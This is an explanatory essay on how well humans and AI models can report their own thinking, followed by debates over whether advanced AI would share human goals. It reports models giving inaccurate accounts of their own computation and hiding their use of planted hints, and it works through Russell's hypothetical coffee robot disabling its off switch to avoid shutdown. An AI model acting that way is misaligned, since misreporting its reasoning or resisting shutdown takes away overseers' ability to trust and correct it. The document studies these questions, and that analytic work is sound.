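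People who lack mental imagery can still have the abilities that others use it for. Zeman's group had earlier studied a retired surveyor, known as MX, who lost his imagery after a heart procedure. They gave him a standard puzzle in which people judge whether two drawings show the same object from different angles. Most people say that they rotate one object in their mind, and they take longer the further it has to turn. MX answered accurately, but his times did not follow that pattern, which suggests he used another method. People reasoning from their own experience of the puzzle might have predicted that he couldn't do it.

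Inner speech varies from person to person too. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt gives people a beeper that sounds at random moments and asks them to note what was in their mind just before each beep. In a study of 30 students he published with Christopher Heavey in 2008, the students were silently talking to themselves in about a quarter of the sampled moments on average, and some never were. In 2024 Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan compared adults who reported a lot of inner speech with those who reported little. Those with little were worse at remembering words and at judging whether the names of pictured objects rhymed, but no worse at switching between tasks. An inner voice seems to help with some kinds of thinking and to be unnecessary for others.

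Researchers still disagree about how far to trust even these careful reports. Hurlburt and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel questioned one woman, Melanie, at length about what she noted at each beep. According to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*, they never agreed, and Hurlburt remained optimistic about such reports while Schwitzgebel remained pessimistic.

### Two gaps

Drawing a conclusion about AI from a person's description of her thinking requires two inferences. The first is from what she reports to how her mind works, and the second is from how human minds work to how minds in general work. The experiments on stockings, faces and homes all concern the first inference.

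Suppose researchers closed that gap completely, so that when a chess player describes how she found a brilliant move, a perfect brain scanner confirms every step, including the ones she experienced as intuition. They would know one way to find such a move, but not whether it is the only way. Chess programs have found brilliant moves by searching through enormous numbers of positions. Even among humans, methods can differ, since MX solved his puzzle correctly without the pictures that other people consider essential. To show that a feature of human thought is necessary for a task, someone has to study the task itself, or other minds that can do it. Asking an AI model how it does the task can't replace that research, because its description may be as wrong as a shopper's explanation of why she chose the stockings on the right.

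## Accounts of thinking from the inside, tested on machines

Psychologists can seldom compare a person's account of her thinking with the thinking itself. Engineers, however, can write a program that does what the account describes and test how well it works. Researchers can also inspect a working program and compare its steps with its own description of them.

### Programs written from think-aloud transcripts

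In the late 1950s Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw built the General Problem Solver, or GPS. They drew on recordings of students who thought aloud while turning one logical formula into another. The students seemed to notice what was wrong and look for something to fix it, and GPS worked the same way:

1. Compare the present situation with the goal and pick out a difference.
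2. Choose an operation that reduces differences of that kind.
3. If the operation can't be used yet, make using it a new goal and go back to step 1.

In Newell and Simon's everyday example, a father wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between where they are and where he wants them to be is distance, which a car can reduce. The car won't start, so starting it becomes his new goal, and for that he needs a battery.

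The steps GPS took matched long stretches of what the students said, and by 1969 it had handled eleven kinds of problem, including simple calculus. But it never got far beyond puzzles. For each kind of problem, a person first had to specify what the objects were, which operations existed and which differences each one reduced. That description takes a page for a puzzle about crossing a river, but for the father with the flat battery it includes much of what an adult knows about cars and shops, which nobody mentions when thinking aloud.

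Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined another forecast from the period, in the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched AI research. They think it would have looked like the most reliable estimate available, but it was wildly inaccurate. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider, did much better. He also argued from what skill is like from the inside, but he stressed that skilled people mostly respond to a situation without consulting rules. He was therefore right about why rule-based programs would stall, though he lost to a chess program in 1967.

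### What experts could not put into words

In the 1970s developers tried supplying the missing knowledge directly. They interviewed specialists and wrote down the answers as if-then rules, creating programs that became known as expert systems. Some were very good. MYCIN, a Stanford program with several hundred rules, recommended drugs for serious infections. In a 1979 evaluation using ten cases of meningitis, outside specialists who didn't know which advice came from the program accepted 65 per cent of its recommendations, and between 42.5 and 62.5 per cent of those from five members of Stanford's medical faculty.

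Getting the rules out of the experts was slow, and Edward Feigenbaum, a leader of this work, called it the field's bottleneck. An expert would state a rule and mention an exception only after seeing the program apply the rule and give a silly answer.

In 1980 Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky measured what such interviews can miss. They wrote one set of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases by questioning a plant pathologist, and had a program derive another set from 290 diagnosed plants. On new cases, the pathologist's rules ranked the right disease first about 72 per cent of the time, and the derived rules about 98 per cent. The pathologist may well have been better at diagnosing plants than at explaining how he did it. Learning from examples avoids that difficulty, and today's neural networks acquire most of their skills this way.

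### What feels easy and what feels hard

Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them a one-year-old's ability to see and move was extremely hard. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, because animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly tended to die. Abstract reasoning is recent, so people do it slowly and notice themselves doing it.

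If he is right, the feeling of effort reflects how much of a task passes through conscious attention, and is a poor guide to how much computation the task needs. Multiplying 36 by 24 feels like work because we consciously go through the steps one at a time. Recognising a friend in a crowd takes far more processing, but we experience only seeing the friend.

The paradox is largely out of date for vision. Machines matched people on a standard image-recognition test in 2015, and driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. Robots also walk and run over rough ground. The paradox holds better for manual tasks. A model has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but robots are still unreliable at clearing up a cluttered kitchen they have never seen, which many children can do. Evolution may not be the whole reason, since developers can train models on trillions of written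 words but have no comparable record of what fingers feel. The grid games of *ARC-AGI-3* were another example of the paradox until models closed most of the gap with people during 2026.

The paradox also rests on a selection of tasks. Nobody remarks on tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as sorting a short list, or hard for both, such as forecasting next month's weather.

### Kasparov and Deep Blue

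Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, based a forecast about chess computers on how the game feels to a great player. In a 1989 interview reprinted in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an interviewer asked him whether a computer would ever be champion. Although two leading grandmasters had already lost to programs, he called the idea ridiculous and said, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" He explained that by intelligence he also meant intuition and imagination.

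On 10 February 1996, in the first game of Garry Kasparov's match against IBM's Deep Blue, the computer gave up a pawn with no forced way of winning it back. Kasparov had thought that a computer couldn't see the long-term consequences of such a change in the pawn structure. He later called it "a wonderful and extremely human move" and said he might have played it himself. He lost that game but won the match 4–2, mainly by avoiding positions that gave the machine something definite to calculate. He concluded that it had a strange, inflexible kind of intelligence and that he had a few years left before a computer would beat him in a match. An improved Deep Blue beat him 3½–2½ in May 1997.

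Deep Blue chose a move by trying the legal moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on. It scored the position at the end of each sequence, then worked backwards on the assumption that each side would pick its own best move. One processor searched the first few moves, 29 others searched the next few, and 480 purpose-built chips searched the rest (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001, *Deep Blue*).

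In the 1997 match, the machine averaged 126 million positions a second in searches longer than a minute, and its highest sustained speed was 330 million. The supplement's figure of two billion is about sixteen times the builders' average. At its average speed, the machine examined about 23 billion positions in three minutes. This let it search every line about six moves ahead for each player, and further where one side had few sensible replies.

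The supplement attributes Deep Blue's inspired-looking moves to this search and calls its scoring of positions "dumb". The builders give more credit to chess knowledge. The 1997 chips scored positions on about 8,000 features, including king safety and the pawn structure that Kasparov thought a computer couldn't appreciate. After the 1996 defeat, Campbell and colleagues judged the search good enough and spent most of their time improving the scoring. They added features to correct faults that had shown up against Kasparov and in practice games with the grandmaster Joel Benjamin.

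Deep Blue relied on a good deal of human judgement, encoded as numbers in a formula. It won without any love of chess or flashes of inspiration. Kasparov was right that something like intuition helps. According to the supplement, Stockfish, a leading modern program, combines search with a neural network that rates positions without searching ahead, and it plays worse if either is removed. But Kasparov was wrong to assume that nothing could substitute for intuition.

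### How a language model adds two numbers

Unlike Deep Blue, a language model can describe how it reached an answer, and researchers can now compare some of these descriptions with what happens inside the model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59 when it has to answer at once.

They found parallel routes. One estimates the sum, so a number near 36 plus a number near 60 gives a number near 92. Another works out only the last digit, so a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

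When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. They traced the sum in that conversation too and found the same parallel routes.

Their tools capture only a fraction of what the network computes, so they might have missed a carrying step. But they also tested the last-digit component by changing it. The same component helps the model predict the year in some academic citations, where the year equals the journal's volume number plus the year before the journal began. When they replaced "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" with "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as the arithmetic requires.

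Anthropic suggests that the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition from text in which people describe carrying, but learned to add through training that adjusted the network until it produced the right digits. Nothing required the model's method of adding to match its explanation.

Longer written reasoning sometimes goes wrong in the same way. When Claude worked through a problem involving the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched what the researchers saw inside the model. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which models used hints planted in a question but acknowledged them in their reasoning only a minority of the time.

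### Why a model's words are weak evidence

How much a report should change our minds depends on how much likelier it is if true than if false:

odds after the report = odds before × P(report if the process is there) / P(report if it is not).

Suppose a model trained on schoolbooks would say "I carried the 1" 95 per cent of the time whether or not it had carried anything. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the report doesn't change the odds that it carried. The same problem applies when a model talks about intuition, boredom or an inner voice, because people have written about all of these at length. Asking ten more models trained on the same text adds little evidence, since they are no more independent than ten people repeating one rumour.

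Denials of inner states have the same weakness. Developers train assistants in how to talk about themselves, so a denial may reflect that training.

A better test uses a fact about the model that it could not have learned from human text and that an outsider could not guess. Philosophers use the term *privileged access* for a way of knowing one's own states that others lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can notice without watching what you do. It also describes a model that seemed able to report its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks words. This failed the test because a different model shown the same text could work out the temperature just as well.

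### Planting a thought and asking about it

Lindsey created such facts by planting concepts in Claude's network, as described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first released by Anthropic in 2025). As a network reads and writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded Claude's activations when someone asked it about a word such as "dust" and subtracted its average activations for other words, which left a pattern that stood for dust. He then told Claude that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything.

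A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before it had written the concept's name, and then named the right concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time at the best combination of injection strength and place in the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one, though its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent.

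An injection might make the model answer yes more often to any question, so Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no. The yes answers did not increase. An injection of "dust" might also make the model report detecting a thought because that report gives it an opening to talk about dust. Lindsey tested this with a version that invited the model to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, and the detection rate was still 18 per cent.

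Most trials failed, some in odd ways. In one, with the concept "ocean" injected, the model replied that it detected nothing, then added that the ocean remained calm. Even in successful trials, nobody can check the model's further remarks about what the injection felt like.

Another experiment resembles the swapped-photograph studies of choice blindness. Lindsey inserted a stray word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually called the word an accident. When he also planted the pattern representing "bread" in Claude's earlier activations, it tended to accept the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on the text.

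Other researchers have repeated the injection test on models whose inner workings are public. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested two of the largest such models with 821 concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) looked for the parts of the network responsible, mostly in a smaller model, Gemma3-27B.

| Model | Noticed an injection | Noticed and named it | False alarms |
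|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | not given separately | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B (Lederman and Mahowald) | up to 53.9% | up to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Lederman and Mahowald) | up to 31.7% | up to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma3-27B (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*) | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| The same, with its tendency to refuse removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

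The rows are not strictly comparable, partly because Lederman and Mahowald left incoherent replies out of their percentages. But in all the models that allow the comparison, noticing an injected concept is much more common than naming it. When Qwen named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 75 per cent of the time, whichever concept the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own choices with plausible guesses.

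The experiment's controls give reason for some caution. At many places in the network, an injection made Qwen just as likely to say that another model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a better setting, Qwen said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as if it had hands, though it reported injected thoughts more often.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces the detection of injections to components that produce "no" by default and others that switch them off when something disturbs the network. The ability appears only after post-training; before that, Gemma reported an injection about 40 per cent of the time whether or not there had been one. Removing the model's trained tendency to refuse raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, which suggests that many of its denials came from training in how to answer.

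Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that this amounts to introspection. In the original test, a model that can tell only that something is odd does as well as one that monitors its own states. Singh and colleagues added trials that left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Two models that had passed the original test often called this an injected thought. The models still couldn't tell a manipulated prompt from an injected thought when "the prompt has been manipulated" was one of the possible answers.

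That is a serious objection to calling the ability self-monitoring, but it isn't decisive. As Singh and colleagues acknowledge, a system could monitor its own states without knowing what caused them. For example, a person can be sure they have a headache but be wrong about what caused it.

A planted signal may also be unusually easy to find. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, disturbed a model's activations during one of nine sentences and asked it which one. The model was right 89.6 per cent of the time, against 11.1 per cent for guessing. But a very simple classifier reading the model's activations was right 99.1 per cent of the time, and a similar classifier was right 37.2 per cent of the time on an untrained network. Because the disturbance is so easy to detect in the activations, a model that can report it may still be unable to report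 how it adds numbers.

The results also depend on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), giving one model a document about introspection cut its accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent, while similar information improved another's.

### Asking models how they weigh a choice

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested something closer to a useful explanation. One of them, Adam Morris, also led the study of people choosing homes and films. The team trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and a smaller version of it on the choices of 100 imaginary shoppers, such as Macbeth looking for a flat. Each shopper gave random weights to five features, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The training examples contained only the choices, not the weights.

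The researchers used a new set of choices to estimate the weights each model had learned. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it weighed each feature, so it could not work out the answer from its earlier choices.

| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, guessing without the training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
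| After practice at reporting other shoppers' weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Common sense can't explain the accuracy, because the original models had as much of it and their reports were close to useless. The practice also improved the models' reports of weights they already had for new kinds of choice, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. People in Morris's studies averaged between 0.57 and 0.86, but they reported nine weights of their own and had no practice.

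Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. Training a model to choose like Macbeth may have separately taught it to describe Macbeth correctly. Still, the reports were informative about how the model would choose, whereas Haiku's account of addition did not reveal how it adds. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the wider evidence for privileged access mixed. In one study it covers, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model could. In another, models' grammar judgements matched their own word probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

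### Dismissing a method because people don't use it

Concluding that Haiku can't really add because it doesn't carry the 1 would be an example of what Millière and Rathkopf call *mechanistic chauvinism*, a form of anthropocentric bias. They judge a method by how generally it works, and Haiku's routes do well by that standard. Its last-digit component is active in tables of costs and columns of astronomical measurements as well as in plain sums, so the model has learned more than a list of answers. It does seem to have memorised the sums of single digits, as most people have.

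The other bias they describe, *auxiliary oversight*, is to assume that a model that fails a test must lack the ability, when something else may have caused the failure. For example, asking a model which of two sentences is better English tests whether it can make judgements about grammar as well as whether it knows the grammar. Researchers who instead checked which sentence the model assigned the higher probability often got better results. In another case, people had outperformed models on sentences with clauses nested inside each other, but only the people had received instructions and practice. The models did as well or better when they were given a few examples.

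The idea needs limits, because otherwise a defender could blame every failure on something else. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute over letter puzzles of the form "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Models matched people on these puzzles but did much worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Critics concluded that the models could not reason by analogy. Defenders replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which the models did badly. Letting a model run a small program to do the counting would help decide between the two explanations, because its score should recover if counting was the problem.

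## Arguments over whether advanced AI would share human goals

A difference in goals matters more than a difference in method, such as an unfamiliar way of adding numbers, because two equally capable systems with different goals will do different things. In this debate, a system has a goal if it picks actions because they make some outcome more likely, whether or not it feels any desire for that outcome. A chess program has the goal of checkmate in this sense. People who write about advanced AI disagree about how closely its goals would resemble human ones, and each side accuses the other of projecting human psychology onto machines.

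### The monster and the torn dress

Old science-fiction magazine covers sometimes showed a giant alien, the "bug-eyed monster", carrying off a woman in a torn dress. Yudkowsky uses them as an example of projection in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). An insect-like alien with a wholly different evolutionary history would have no reason to find women attractive. Yudkowsky doubts that the artists reasoned that all minds have the same desires. He thinks they treated attractiveness as a property of the woman, like her height, rather than a response in the observer's brain, and so never asked whether the alien would respond the same way.

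He then imagines an artist defending the picture by saying that the monster may start out liking hard shells, but once it discovers how soft human skin is, it will use its advanced technology to change its own tastes. This defense repeats the mistake, because a creature that likes shells has no reason to want to stop liking them. Similarly, someone who expects a very intelligent AI to discover compassion and rewrite itself to be compassionate has to explain why an AI without compassion would want to do that. The example applies equally to anyone who expects an AI to crave power merely because people do.

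### What counting possible minds leaves out

Yudkowsky describes the set of all possible minds, which he calls mind design space, as a huge map on which the whole human species is a dot. He writes that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia, which share some very old molecular machinery. The number of designs that a trillion bits can describe has roughly 300 billion digits, which is a good reason not to assume that every AI would have human motives such as love of offspring or resentment of authority.

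But a count of designs is not a forecast. There are more than 10¹⁴¹ ways to arrange 100 letters, and nearly all of them are gibberish, but the next 100 letters in tomorrow's newspaper will almost certainly make sense. To forecast an AI's goals, we would need to know how likely training is to produce each design:

P(the AI has goal G) = the sum, over all designs with goal G, of P(training produces that design).

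Suppose only one possible AI design in a million cares about human welfare, but training is ten million times as likely to produce any given one of those designs as any given one of the others. The chance of getting an AI that cares is then about 91 per cent. If the factor is ten thousand instead, the chance is about 1 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures, and counting the possible designs would not show how likely training is to produce each one.

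Yudkowsky draws a more careful conclusion in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, that we should work out what a mind will do from its particular makeup. His 2008 chapter compares this with civil engineering. Engineers can't predict how much weight an arbitrary heap of steel will bear, but they can choose a design they understand well enough to promise that it will carry a 30-ton lorry. He feared that AI developers would instead accumulate working algorithms without understanding why they worked. Today's neural network developers are roughly in that position, because they choose the training data and the scoring but don't write the resulting goals. But they know that the data are mostly human writing, which makes some human traits more likely, as the persona selection model implies.

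### Almost any goal with almost any intelligence

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that, in principle, how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be, meaning the goals it pursues for their own sake. He calls this the *orthogonality thesis*, and he uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. On this view, a superintelligent AI could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

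Chess programs illustrate why this is plausible. If a programmer reverses the sign of the scores in a program that searches for the moves most likely to win, it will search equally well for the moves most likely to lose, because both searches require the same skill at looking ahead.

Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long if it could modify itself. A more serious objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would come to understand moral truths and be unable to ignore them. David Hume held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, which would answer the objection, but Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume being right. Even if moral truths move everyone who fully understands them, a system could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever that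 understanding requires.

He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. We might call him irrational, but he could still be very good at arranging his appointments to suit this preference.

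The thesis concerns what is possible, so it doesn't imply that strange goals are likely. Bostrom also guessed that an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, would be easier to build than one with human values. That was reasonable when people imagined programmers writing an AI's goal as a formula. It is less obviously right today, because language models acquire detailed knowledge of human values from text, though that knowledge doesn't guarantee that a model will share those values.

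Even if goals can vary this freely, Bostrom suggests three ways to make some progress in predicting what an unfamiliar AI will do. We may know which goal the designers intended and have reason to think they succeeded in giving it that goal. We may know that the AI was copied from a human brain, in which case it might inherit that person's motives. Or we may be able to work out what would be useful to it whatever its goal.

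In his *instrumental convergence thesis*, Bostrom argues that a few instrumental goals, which are pursued because they help to achieve another goal, would help with a very wide range of final goals. He lists staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Even an AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to recount them, since each recount would slightly raise its confidence that there were 32. If acquiring the resources had no drawback for the AI and it had nothing better to do, it would have no reason to stop.

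Bostrom dislikes calling these tendencies "drives", the researcher Stephen Omohundro's term, because the word suggests an urge. Most adults feel no urge to fill in a tax return, but they do it every year because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of nearly everything they want.

The reasons also have exceptions. Keeping one's present goals is usually useful, but people who decide to have a child may know that they will come to care about things they don't care about now. More intelligence is not always worth having either. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there for life, and then digests part of its own brain.

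### Why a coffee robot would protect its off switch

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the best-known derivation of an instrumental goal in a public 2019 Facebook argument, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. His example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The derivation, slightly expanded, goes as follows.

1. The robot scores 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't. Nothing else affects its score.
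2. There is a probability *p* that somebody will switch the robot off on the way, and a robot that is off can't deliver coffee.
3. The robot can disable its off switch before it sets out. Doing so has a probability *c* of spoiling the delivery in some other way.
4. If the robot leaves the switch alone, it succeeds with probability 1 − *p*. If it disables the switch, it succeeds with probability 1 − *c*.
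5. A robot that always takes the action with the higher expected score will therefore disable the switch whenever *c* is smaller than *p*.

If *p* is 5 per cent and *c* is 1 per cent, disabling the switch raises the chance of coffee from 95 to 99 per cent. In Russell's version, the robot has a button that switches off the human, and pressing it has no downside, so the robot will press it if there is any chance of a shutdown. The derivation doesn't assume that the robot fears death or wants power.

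The conclusion depends on the robot's goal, though, and Russell wants designers to build machines that are uncertain what people want. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that fetching the coffee is worth 1 to its owner, and a 10 per cent chance that it would cause an accident worth −20. It also believes that the owner can tell which is true and will switch it off only to prevent the accident. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If it disables the switch, it can expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1. This robot has a reason to keep its off switch working, at least while it remains uncertain and trusts its owner's judgement.

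### Is the fear of AI itself a projection?

Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist, thinks people who tell stories about AI seizing power make the same mistake as the magazine artists. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he says these stories make about as much sense as worrying that jet planes will one day swoop down and seize our cattle because they fly better than eagles. He argues that human intelligence comes with a wish to dominate rivals because natural selection, a competitive process, produced both. An AI designed by people might be more like the shmoos in the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, which use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for humans to eat.

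The neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made a similar case in 2019 in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argued that AI systems didn't have to survive natural selection, so they never needed a survival instinct. They also cited other animals as evidence that intelligence and dominance are separate. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either. Since males and females of the same species are presumably about equally clever, they concluded that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

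They are right about the films they criticise, in which computers become conscious and then behave like tyrants. But Bostrom and Russell agree that intelligence doesn't bring a love of power with it. Pinker's statement that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence" is very close to the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom and Russell disagree with him about what follows, because they think a system without a love of power could still seek power as a means to something else.

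When Russell put this to them, LeCun and Zador gave several answers, which address different steps of the derivation. LeCun pointed out that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. That is true of a single cup, but not of a standing order to keep the office supplied. Zador replied that attacking people is risky because they, or robots built to protect them, would fight back. In the terms above, he expects *c* to be large. If *c* were 20 per cent, the robot would leave its switch alone unless the chance of being switched off were higher than 20 per cent.

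LeCun mainly answered that designers would add safeguards to the objective. He compared a machine without them to a car without brakes, and asked why anyone would be stupid enough to build one. Suppose designers subtract 0.05 from the robot's score if it touches the switch. With *p* at 5 per cent and *c* at 1 per cent, disabling the switch gains the robot only 0.04, so the penalty stops it. If an unusual situation raises *p* to 50 per cent, the gain is 0.49 and the same penalty is far too small. The designers could choose a larger penalty, but they would also have to foresee every other way the robot might avoid being stopped, such as hiding or persuading its owner to go out.

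LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, once problems appeared. Russell answered that this proved his point, since capable people had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. The episode partly supports each of them. People chose a bad objective and were able to correct it, but the system could not plan against them.

LeCun also argued that if instrumental reasons for dominating others were powerful, solitary animals such as orangutans would try to do it too, and they don't. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an orangutan can't plan years ahead and would gain little from ruling other orangutans. Bostrom expects agents to be much less acquisitive if they lack easy ways to get and use resources, or if they face rivals as strong as themselves.

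Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, thought the two sides might differ partly in how much risk they would tolerate. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9 per cent chance that people can give machines the right objectives, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Alex Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, complains that everyone in the exchange missed the real issue. He says they should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy, given a realistic environment and the range of objectives an agent might have, or how likely training is to teach an agent to seek it.

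### Whether AI systems could start to evolve

Pinker, Zador and LeCun assume that AI will remain outside natural selection. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) calls it strange that evolution gets so little attention in the debate about catastrophic risk. Natural selection occurs whenever things copy themselves with variations and some variants leave more copies than others. It has made pests and bacteria so hard to get rid of that humans have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox. If AI systems copied themselves freely, the ones best at avoiding deletion would become more common, whatever their designers had intended.

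*The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper, compares the present development of AI with domestication. Breeders have selected dogs for docility for thousands of years, and competition between breeders has not made dogs want to rule the breeders. AI companies likewise keep the models that do what customers ask. The comparison fails if AIs begin to reproduce without supervision, and the paper accepts that this could be very dangerous.

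Three biologists and AI researchers take the danger more seriously in an article on "Evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The philosopher Maarten Boudry disputes their warning in *What Does AI Want?*, and his answer to the title question is "nothing much". They agree about what natural selection does to things that reproduce freely, but disagree about whether people will keep control of how AI systems are copied.

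### Drexler's complaint about rational agents

The coffee robot has no human emotions, but it may be humanlike in having one goal and choosing the action with the best expected result. Eric Drexler points out in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that this picture of a rational agent began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. People who warn against anthropomorphism may therefore have stopped attributing hatred and ambition to AI while still assuming that an intelligent system is a single actor with a purpose.

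Drexler later wrote that AI safety research had adopted an "unconditional anthropomorphism that approaches dogma". Every animal has one body and one point of view, does one thing after another, and has to keep that body alive to reproduce. None of this has to be true of an AI. In *The Resource Frame* (2026), he contrasts two ways of thinking about AI. In the "creature frame", people expect a capable system to pursue its own ends and resist its constraints. In the other, they see AI as a resource they can apply to tasks.

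A company that needs a contract in Korean could have one system translate it, a second compare the translation with the original, a third check the legal terms, and a lawyer approve the result. Each system may be better than any human at its task, but it stops when the task is done. It has no later work to protect, so the second step of the coffee derivation doesn't apply.

The derivation is correct for anything that chooses actions by their expected effect on a lasting goal, wherever the idea of such an agent came from, so Drexler's history of the rational agent doesn't refute it. But he does show that high intelligence alone doesn't make a system that kind of agent. Somebody has to build it that way, or training has to produce it unintentionally.

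Drexler thinks nobody needs to build a powerful single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 Years*, a look back at his report, he says he knows of no persuasive argument that such agents are more valuable than equally capable arrangements of task-focused ones. But he also observes that research groups aspire to build them while warning of the dangers. Customers may want them too. Someone planning a complicated journey would probably rather use one assistant that remembers the plan and rebooks missed connections than deal with a dozen separate services. A group of narrow systems could do the same if something coordinated them, but the whole arrangement might then behave much like a single agent with a lasting goal.

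### Learning from how people come to care

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope draw a very different lesson from the human case in *Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment*, the first essay in *Shard Theory* (2022), a series by Pope, Turner and colleagues. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals that people intend. Humans are the only general intelligences known to have developed human values, so Turner and Pope want researchers to understand how this happens well enough to adapt the process. They treat people as proof that some learning process makes an intelligent system care about particular things in the world, such as a sister or a village, but they don't expect an AI to develop the same values automatically.

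Turner argues that genes can directly wire in only responses to signals much simpler than the concept of death, such as a sweet taste or a pain in the foot. A child learns the concept of death from experience, and the brain cells that come to represent it differ from one child to the next. The genome doesn't specify which cells these will be, so it can't contain an instruction to make them trigger fear. On this view, people must learn most of their more complicated values.

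Shard theory is an account of how human values form. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Berkeley research centre where Turner was working, uses friendship as an example. When you see a friend smile, your brain's reward system responds. Your brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit or to tell a joke, so that they come more readily in similar situations. After many such occasions, you develop a lasting tendency to favour your friend's company, which Pope and Turner call a shard. On this account, a value is an influence on your decisions, activated by certain situations.

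A person has many competing shards. On a cold evening, one may favour going out to see a friend while another favours going to bed. As the person gets better at predicting consequences, the friendship shard also begins to favour plans that protect the friendship in later years.

This could explain why people don't simply pursue reward. If someone offered you a machine that would stimulate your brain's reward centre for the rest of your life, but you could never see your family again, you would probably refuse. Your family helped trigger reward while your values were forming, and you came to care about them rather than the reward. Turner and Pope think an AI's training might similarly leave it caring about the things its developers reward it for protecting.

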